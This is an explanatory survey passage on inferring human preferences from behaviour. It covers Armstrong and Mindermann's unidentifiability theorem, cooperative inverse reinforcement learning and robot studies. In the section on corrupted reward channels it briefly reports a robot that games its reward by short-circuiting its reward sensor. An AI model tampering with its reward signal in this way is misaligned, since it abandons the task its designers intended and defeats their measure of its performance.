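A planner is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including their biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann define it as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. They describe a person by a planner-reward pair (p, R), which they call compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

| Person | Reward for a cookie | Reward for an apple | Planner |
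|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie-lover | 1 | 0 | Take the snack with the highest reward |
| Cookie-hater | −1 | 0 | Take the snack with the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Take the cookie, whatever the rewards are |

The planner in the bottom row ignores the reward, so we can attribute any reward to this person, such as a strong preference for apples, and the pair still predicts that they take the cookie. The same construction works for any policy π and any reward function R. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Then p(R) = π, so every reward is compatible with every policy.

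Suppose human24 prefers either cookies (hypothesis C) or apples (hypothesis A), and has one of four planners: a rational one, a perverse one, one that always takes the cookie or one that always takes the apple. That makes eight pairs of planner and reward. If all eight start out equally likely, seeing human24 take a cookie rules out four of them, and C is true in two of the four that remain. The probability of C therefore stays at 0.5, however many cookies human24 takes.

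Now suppose the observer starts out 90 per cent sure that human24 is rational, and gives the perverse planner 2 per cent and the other two planners 4 per cent each. The cookie now raises the probability of C to 0.94. The behaviour is the same as before, so all of this confidence comes from what the observer already thought about human24's planner.

Watching human24 in another house doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the person's entire policy, including what the person would do in every other house. Watching someone in a new environment can help when the ambiguity comes from reward shaping.

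### How badly a robot can do

There is a limit to how much caution can help a robot that doesn't know the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this limit for robots that receive unreliable reward signals. In one of their examples, a house robot gets the highest possible reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating human behaviour as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour.

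Regret is again the reward lost compared with the best policy. The theorem is that, for any robot policy π,

largest regret of π under any R ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy under any R

The proof pairs each reward with its opposite. Suppose the robot has to serve the human ten snacks. Either cookies are worth 1 and apples 0, or the reverse. If the robot serves k cookies, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. The two add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The worst possible regret is 10, from getting every snack wrong. The robot can limit its regret to 5 by serving five of each, and no plan does better.

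This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely it is. An observer who gives C a probability of 0.94 can serve ten cookies and expect a regret of only 0.6. The theorem is therefore alarming only to someone who has no reason to think some planners are more likely than others. Simplicity might seem to provide one.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

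At the counter, all three explanations are short. A person's whole policy is much longer, because it covers what they would do in every exam, argument and game of chess. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any such policy and that nobody would accept as a description of a person:

- The planner returns the policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere. This person wants nothing.
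- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does in each state and 0 for anything else. This person wants to do exactly what they do. If they lose a game of chess, they wanted to make every losing move.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. This person does what they hate in every situation.

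These degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be. For any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Given a program for the policy, we can build each degenerate pair with a few more lines of code. Suppose the shortest program for human24's policy takes 1,000,000 bits and each of these steps adds at most 100 bits. Then no compatible pair is shorter than 999,900 bits, and none of the degenerate pairs is longer than 1,000,100.

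Another construction starts from the pair we think is right. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that reverses the reward and then plans as p would, so that −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose human24 is a forgetful, short-sighted person who loves cookies. A model of human24 pairs a reward function, which represents what they want, with a planner, which represents how they act on it. Putting a minus sign in front of both gives a second pair that is barely more complex and predicts exactly the same behaviour, but reverses everything human24 wants.

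The remaining step is to argue that a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every human error in every situation. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need less detail, because under them a person either never makes a mistake or loses 1 at every step.

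Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In research on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. Whoever picks a reasonable pair of preferences and decision process therefore adds information about their own culture and history that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite, as evidence for their view, that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and haven't found one.

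### Which parts are proved

The claims in this argument have quite different standing.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Every reward is compatible with every policy | Proved |
| Any robot policy can have at least half the worst possible regret | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair | Proved for languages in which the constructions cost at most c bits |
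| A pair and its mirror pair are within c bits of each other | Proved on the same condition |
| In ordinary programming languages, c is small | Argued informally |
| The reasonable pair is well above the minimum | Conjectured |

The choice of programming language matters because one could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes an enormously long program. Switching between two languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like, depending on the languages. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if it can express their basic operations briefly, as most real languages can. For instance, a short loop can find the best value in a list. Nobody has settled which languages are reasonable in general.

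Pairs within c bits of each other can also differ greatly in probability. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits makes one pair about a million times more probable than another. In a particular language, the cookie-lover might therefore be far more probable than the mirror pair. But engineers often describe a machine as minimising a loss instead of maximising a reward, and in a language built around minimising, the mirror pair could be the shorter one.

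Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider penalising programs that take a long time to run, but the planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the interpretation that the person wants nothing, and penalising only complicated planners favours the interpretation that they want whatever they do. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an informal version of the argument. In a note introducing it, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks it suggests, but doesn't establish, that the penalties used in machine learning would fail too.

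### The simplest program might be the right one

The main objection is to the conjecture. The reasonable pair may itself be the shortest way to generate the policy.

Suppose a person walks to the cookie in 1,000 different kitchens, taking 20 steps in each. Each step goes in one of four directions, which takes 2 bits to record, so a full list takes 40,000 bits. A program that finds the shortest route to the cookie might reproduce the whole list in a few hundred bits. The same behaviour could also be explained by saying that the person wants nothing, but a short planner for that person would still have to find the shortest route. It would become "ignore the reward and take the shortest route to the cookie", which is the sensible explanation plus an extra instruction, and so slightly longer. If a person's whole policy can be compressed in this way, a search that starts with the shortest programs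 will find the reasonable pair of planner and reward before the degenerate ones.

Neither Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs nor their arguments for the conjecture rule out this possibility. The reasonable pair is certainly complicated and contains information that isn't in the policy, but both are true of any program that generates a person's behaviour. Nobody has found the pair, but that doesn't rule out the possibility either, just as the lack of a complete theory of physics doesn't show that none exists.

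The comparison with physics also suggests that the argument would rule out too much. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions. One could suppose instead that there were no initial conditions and that the only law is that everything happens exactly as it did. By the reasoning above, this theory is at most slightly longer than the simplest one, but it is useless for working out what would have happened if things had been different, since changing the initial conditions changes nothing. Yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

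Armstrong answers that physicists have a different task. They want to predict what happens, including in experiments that nobody has run. The equivalent for human24 is finding the policy, and dividing that policy into a planner and a reward is a further step. Treating someone as having a reward is an interpretation we adopt for a purpose, such as predicting what they do or, as here, finding preferences that a robot could satisfy. Physicists with unlimited data and reasoning power could finish their task, but with the same resources we would still have to choose an interpretation of human24.

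Armstrong also argues that the reasonable pair must be longer because it generates both the policy and a record of the person's mistakes. This argument holds only if there is no simple way to work out the mistakes from the policy, which is the point in dispute.

The mirror pair seems to me too strong a case to answer this way, and it shows where the comparison with physics fails.

The mirror pair's two minus signs do no harm as long as we use its planner and reward together. They cancel out, as they would in a physical theory, and leave the predictions unchanged. But a helpful robot keeps the pair's reward and replaces the planner with a better one of its own. The minus signs then no longer cancel out, and the robot works to keep human24 away from cookies.

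The program for the 1,000 kitchens also refers to the cookie without marking it as something human24 wants, rather than just where human24 goes. Nobody has shown that the reasonable pair is more complex than the alternatives, so the objection is correct on that point. But someone who found the shortest program would still have to decide which part of it was the reward, and the shortest program for a real person may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

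### Perfect prediction and human error

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a related conclusion without measuring complexity. His "easy goal inference problem" assumes unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this version wide open.

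Suppose the table shows that human24 will eat a cookie at three in the morning. A robot can improve its model of human24 until it predicts this perfectly. If it then acts on the model, it does exactly what human24 would have done. To do better than human24, it has to know which of human24's actions are mistakes. Greater accuracy doesn't help with that, because a perfect model reproduces the mistakes too.

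Christiano doubts that a full description of human mistakes would be easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. We also can't train a program to find such a description in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions. And if we asked what the human brain is optimised for, the most likely principled answer would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what most people mean by their values.

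He makes an exception for narrow tasks in which people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Driving from one place to another is such a task, but designing a city or running a company probably isn't. This fits IRL's success in route planning, where a robot that drives as well as an experienced taxi driver is already useful.

### What could supply the missing assumptions

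Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that it can't deduce from observation alone. People must already have some, because the theorem applies to us too, yet we constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and we often agree.

One option is to give the robot these shared judgements. A commenter on Armstrong's essay argues that a few obvious ones would help a lot. For example, the commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than stab themselves, which seems enough to reject any reward that favours the stabbing. Armstrong agrees that very little information would rule out the degenerate pairs, but expects many other simple, wrong rewards to remain. Excluding them all would amount to writing the right reward by hand. The commenter replies that each test removes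 a large share of the harmful rewards, so the remainder might be safe enough. Nobody has written out a set of tests that would settle this. The approach also assumes that shared judgements are correct and that, where cultures disagree, somebody has chosen whose to use.

Listening to what people say doesn't solve the problem by itself, because speaking is also an action. If human24 says "I wish I could stop eating cookies", the policy already includes that statement, and the mirror pair predicts the same words. To learn from them, the robot has to assume that human24 is sincere and knows what they want. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, one proposal is to ask people how they want their lives to go and to learn the rest from that. The reply is that this is itself a model of human error, in which people may be mistaken in anything they do except when they talk about how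 they want their lives to go. The person who made the proposal admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about that too. The assumption might still be close enough to the truth to give good results.

Evidence about the brain could distinguish between people who behave identically. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand, those two rewards are exact opposites. Suppose we could read the program that Alice follows. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is above a half, she seems to want the money. If it calls because Bob's confident manner suggests that she will probably lose, she seems to be attracted to him and want him to win. But this works only if we know that the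 part of the program labelled "cards" really represents the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

We can fully understand how an agent works and still not know what its reward is. Armstrong describes an agent whose workings we know completely, which presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent might like the first button, in which case the switch resembles coercive brain surgery. It might like the second, in which case the switch frees it from an annoying obligation. Or the switch might change which button it likes. To choose between these interpretations, we need a view about which changes to a person count as interference.

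### Restricting the planners

Most researchers restrict the planner instead, by assuming that people are at least noisily rational. This rules out a person who hates cookies but perversely eats them. But the assumption may be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the relationship between preferences and behaviour as practically impossible to capture fully in a simple model.

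de Font-Reaulx's proposal to infer some of a person's values from others doesn't fix their direction, because the formula still holds if we reverse the sign of every reward and value in it. We also have to assume that people generally act to promote what they value.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much a program can learn from data about the way people plan. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around grids, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, and trained a neural network to infer how each person planned and what they wanted. The program assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. This assumption still allows the mirror pair, since someone could consistently act against their own goals.

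The researchers therefore assumed that people are close to rational, and built this in by first training the network to imitate a rational planner. A robot that acted on the inferred rewards then earned 86.4 per cent of the available reward on average, compared with 2.6 per cent without that initial training. Yet the network without the initial training was better at predicting a rational person's actions in new grids with the walls moved. It predicted 72.4 per cent of them, compared with 63.6 per cent for the other network. The robot using its inferred rewards also earned 2.6 per cent for every kind of person, which suggests that the learned planner contained nearly all the information about behaviour and the reward almost none, much as in the case of the person who wants nothing.

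The assumption of near-rationality is least accurate for the people whose mistakes matter most. Shah and colleagues also tried replacing it with tasks in which the program knew the person's reward. The program learned from those tasks how the person planned, then used this to infer rewards in other tasks. This version earned 89.5 per cent, but its neural network only approximated the person's planning. When the person was rational, it earned 86.9 per cent, while inference with an exact model of their planning earned 98.1 per cent.

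*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner and trains a network on many examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, so that it learns to predict the reward directly from behaviour. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, some demonstrators reached towards the place where an object should go without picking it up. A robot trained on the inferred reward covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the demonstrators made no progress. The network also handled demonstrators who reached for the mirror image of the target, because its training examples paired such reaches with the true reward.

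This method could recognise a perverse cookie-hater if its training examples included such people and were labelled with what they wanted. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it infers rewards as well as the behaviour allows, but only if people behave the same way during training and in use. In their experiments, the simulator supplied the true rewards. For real people, somebody would have to find out what many of them wanted before the robot could learn to infer it from behaviour.

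## Paperclips or staples: a human who teaches and a robot that asks

The methods described so far treat a demonstration as something the person would have done anyway. People who know that a robot is learning from them may behave differently, for instance by slowing down or showing it where the spare coffee is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed cooperative IRL for such people. Ordinary IRL assumes that people do a task efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it.

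In the main example, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, and the robot at first treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. A human acting as if alone makes two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, because one staple and one paperclip are worth only 1. A robot that expects people to act this way infers that θ is below 0.5. The average of that range is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. They are worth only 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to this human.

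If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5, since at any other value someone acting alone would have made two of the same thing. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 in total. The human loses 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the rest.

| The human makes | The robot then makes | Total value to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ) |
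| One of each | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 2θ + 90θ = 92θ |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ > 41/92. It beats making two paperclips when 51 > 92θ, that is, when θ < 51/92. So the human should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, instead of only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The robot's best replies stay the same once it knows that the human is teaching. If the human makes two staples, the robot can now infer that θ is below 41/92 and averages 0.22, so making 90 staples is still best. If the human makes one of each, θ averages 0.5, so making 50 of each is still best. Over all values of θ, teaching raises the average total from 69 to 69.27. The average would be 69.28 if the robot knew θ from the start, so teaching achieves nearly all the improvement that better information could bring, though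 that improvement is very small in this example.

### What the robot has to remember

A cooperative IRL game is a two-player Markov decision process, so the transition probabilities and the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depend on both players' actions. It also specifies the possible values of θ and a starting distribution over states and θ. Both players know this distribution and see the state and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ. The definition includes no bonus for teaching or learning, so the players teach or learn only when doing so raises their shared reward.

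When two players cooperate and each has private information, the best plan for one can depend on everything the other may have seen, and finding it can take doubly exponential time. In this game the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can convert the game into a problem for a single decision-maker who can't see θ. They prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, which is the probability it gives each value of θ. Once the robot has updated its belief, it doesn't need to remember when the human made the staples.

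If the human has finished acting and the robot will learn nothing more, the robot should act as though θ equalled its average under the robot's belief, as it did with 0.25 above. A third theorem generalises the human's part of the example by showing that, in some games, the human's best response to a robot running IRL is to break the assumption that IRL makes about people.

These results describe the best that two players can do if they agree on their policies in advance. Finding such policies is still hard. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study repeated assistance games (the broader name for games of this kind), in which the players have to learn how to work together. They give efficient methods that achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible joint reward, minus a per-round shortfall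 that shrinks as more rounds are played. They also prove that guaranteeing a higher percentage is computationally intractable.

### Demonstrations meant to teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared ordinary and instructive demonstrations in a simulated grid. A simulated human steered for the first half of each game, and then the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest near a particular point, and the robot used maximum-entropy IRL to infer the weights. The expert demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. The instructive one chose the path that maximised

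θ · f(path) − η × ‖f_θ − f(path)‖²

Here, as in maximum-entropy IRL, θ is the list of true weights and f(path) is the list of feature totals for a path. f_θ is the list of totals the robot would expect from someone with those weights, and η sets how much the demonstrator cares about matching them. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that square is. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, which helps a robot that later starts near the second one.

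The researchers tried both demonstrators on 500 random sets of weights. The robot had less regret after instructive demonstrations, and its inferred reward was closer to the true one on two other measures. The F statistic, which would be around 1 if the type of demonstration made no difference, was above 962 for all three measures. Teaching helped more with 3 features than with 10.

It also worked best when the robot assumed a moderate beta, because purely random choices and perfect ones both reveal little about the reward. The teacher in these tests was a program that knew exactly how the robot learned, which people rarely know.

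In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show that ordinary IRL can leave a person with no way to get what they want. In their example, a human and a robot are building one of two shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The human places one block, then the robot places one.

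Someone who wants the first shape puts their block at the side. Someone who wants the second and acts as if alone is equally likely to put it at the side or on top. If b is the robot's initial probability for the first shape, and it assumes that people never make mistakes, then after seeing a block at the side its probability is

b / (b + (1 − b) / 2) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is 0.2, this is 0.33, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the second shape. If the human puts a block on top instead, the first shape is already spoiled. Whenever b is below a third, nothing the human does produces the first shape, and assuming people are more rational doesn't help.

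The problem disappears if the robot assumes the human is teaching. A teacher who wants the second shape would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt which shape they want. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape. Teaching takes no extra work here, since both blocks of the second shape have to be placed anyway and the order doesn't matter. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal and signalling takes no extra work, one round of such reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies. They checked this by calculation in the block example, without human participants.

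### When ordinary behaviour looks like teaching

A robot that assumes teaching can go wrong with someone who is just getting on with the task. With b at 0.2, the robot in the block example completes the right shape this often:

| | Person acts as if alone | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Robot assumes people act as if alone | 80% | 80% |
| Robot assumes people teach | 60% | 100% |

The figure is 60 per cent because half of the people who want the second shape happen to put their block at the side, and the robot takes this as a request for the first. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that the four combinations come in this order, allowing for ties, in every game where both players want the same thing. The proof assumes only that each robot is the best partner for the kind of person it expects, and that teaching works at least as well as ordinary behaviour with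 a robot that expects ordinary behaviour. Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is therefore never better than the opposite mistake.

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed grids with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants were paid only for their own score, while others were also paid for the score of a learner who would see their demonstration.

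As the theorem predicts, the robot did worse when it mistook ordinary behaviour for teaching than when it made the opposite mistake. But even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected ordinary behaviour did slightly better than the one that expected teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70 per cent of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone acting alone. In simulations, a mixture like this lowered the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching to 90 per cent, which would still have been higher than the other robot's. The real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in other ways.

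Giving the robot a model that predicted people better didn't help. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example, adapted here to office supplies. Suppose three people want paperclips, and two of them make two paperclips while the third makes one of each. Six people want staples, and four of them make two staples while two make one of each. The model that predicts behaviour best has exactly these frequencies. But if the robot initially assumes that the two wants are equally common, this model gives them equal probability when the robot sees one of each. A worse model, which exaggerates how often people who want staples make one of each, gives staples the correct probability of two thirds. It does better only because its error offsets the robot's mistaken prior, and a designer who checked only the predictions of behaviour would choose the other model.

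Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching gives the person more control, whether or not that expectation is accurate. This is true in the block example for someone who knows how the robot will interpret each move. The table shows that someone who doesn't know this is worse off, so the case for such a robot seems much stronger for a trained operator than for a visitor.

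Hadfield-Menell describes an extreme version of the same trade-off in an interview on the podcast AXRP. Someone in a tiny maze could spell out their whole reward function in binary by stepping left and right. A robot that knows the code would learn far more than it could from watching the person solve the maze, but if it has the code slightly wrong, there is no limit to how badly it can do, and it may pursue the opposite of what the person wants. Ordinary demonstrations convey less but are safer, because they rely only on people being reasonably good at getting what they want.

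### A partner who doesn't fit the model

Cooperative IRL keeps the robot from wanting the coffee for itself and gives people a reason to demonstrate preferences that efficient behaviour would not reveal. But the robot still needs a model of how people choose, and a wrong model has much the same consequences as in the example of the short-sighted walker.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of human model matters when training an assistant to help people build houses in the video game *Minecraft*. Only the person knows which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs they are building. The researchers compared eight models of human players with recordings of five real ones. Working alone for ten minutes, the real players finished 80 per cent of a house on average. An approximately noisily rational model finished 99 per cent but predicted individual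 actions very badly. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but finished just 41 per cent, because its small errors accumulated. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 75 per cent.

An assistant trained with that combined model reduced the building actions the simulated player needed from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that the assistant often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

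Corrections like these help if the right design is among those the assistant considers. Suppose the human in the office has a nearly full drawer, so every item after the first ten is a nuisance. No value of θ from 0 to 1 makes an extra paperclip bad. The human makes one of each, and the robot confidently adds another 100 items. No combination of paperclips and staples the human made could prevent this, because the robot starts with zero probability that extra items are a nuisance, and evidence can't raise a probability from zero.

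Hadfield-Menell thinks missing features cause many real failures. His example is a website that measures how much people use it but not how much they regret it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more fundamental objection that the robot in an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. The basic game also assumes that the human knows θ from the start, which leaves out people who are still learning what they like.

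### Asking about the laptop

A robot can also ask for the demonstrations it needs. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time, but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not mind how close the cup gets to the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. To represent the difference, Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

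P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × fᵢ(path))

If the person ignores feature i, βᵢ is near zero and every value of the weight θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated people who either attend to the feature or ignore it. It then names the features the person probably neglected, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When learning from these, it assumes a high βᵢ for the features it named and a low one for the rest.

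Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. In one condition the robot asked for more demonstrations without explanation, in another it first showed what it would currently do, and in the third it named the neglected feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. Demonstrations given after the robot named the feature improved its choices by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward. Demonstrations in the other two conditions made its choices worse, by 0.018 when it gave no explanation and by 0.016 when it showed its plan.

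Most of that difference came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature named also made the robot worse, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The question still seems useful, because it gives the robot a good reason to assume that people were paying attention to the laptop, and most participants said they had been. The question didn't measurably reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it. Another five preferred to see the robot's plan, and one of them said this made it easier to correct.

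The study didn't test whether the robot can tell neglect from indifference. The researchers told participants in advance that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask whether a feature matters at all. For the laptop, that would be quicker than three more trips across the table.

### Language models as the model of the person

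Under the softmax rule, a robot has to solve a separate planning problem for each goal the person might have. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead. A person and a robot build a structure from coloured pieces, and each sees only a picture of how it should look from their own side. For each picture the person might have, the language model predicts what the person would plausibly do. It then rates how well each prediction matches what the person did, and this rating replaces the softmax probability in Bayes' rule.

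Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. Their average score on a trust questionnaire beforehand was 68.6.

| Robot | Average steps | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that infers the person's goal | 5.2 | 84.9 |
| The same language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 81.1 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 57.1 |

All five people finished the structure with both language-model robots. Four of them gave up on the third robot in frustration, so its 10.2 steps are mostly from unfinished attempts. The robot that inferred goals considered four possible pictures, and the average probability it gave the right one started at 0.25 and rose with each of two updates. With only five people, the small gap between the first two rows could easily be chance.

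The third robot's failure is more informative. In simulation, two such policies trained as partners succeeded in all ten attempts, taking five steps on average. When one of them worked with a language model instead, the pair failed all ten times. The policies had presumably learned habits that worked only with their training partners, which is the danger of private codes that Hadfield-Menell describes.

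A language model can also extend the list of goals. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built a robot arm that people steer with a joystick while a language model keeps proposing what they might be trying to do, such as opening the oven. The robot raises the probability of goals that require moving in the same direction as the person. Once a goal's probability passes 0.8, the robot gently helps with it. If the person's movements go against every proposed goal, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes the mismatch into account when it proposes new goals.

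Twelve people used the arm for tasks that nobody had listed in advance, and eleven preferred it to the joystick alone and to two other assistants. Participants were about as fast and successful with it as with the joystick alone, but spent less time steering. The method partly solves the problem of a true goal missing from the list. However, the robot detects a missing goal only if the person's movements reveal it, and someone picking up a sponge to throw it out starts with the same movements as someone who means to clean a plate. The robot also drops goals that the language model proposes only once, so it is most likely to miss unusual goals.

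People can mention an unusual want in conversation. The system in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to propose goals after each round of dialogue, rank them by how well they fit what the person has said, and remove those that no longer apply. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest going further by training chat assistants through assistance games in which a language model plays the human. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that an assistant trained with such a partner may not cope with real people, who rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.
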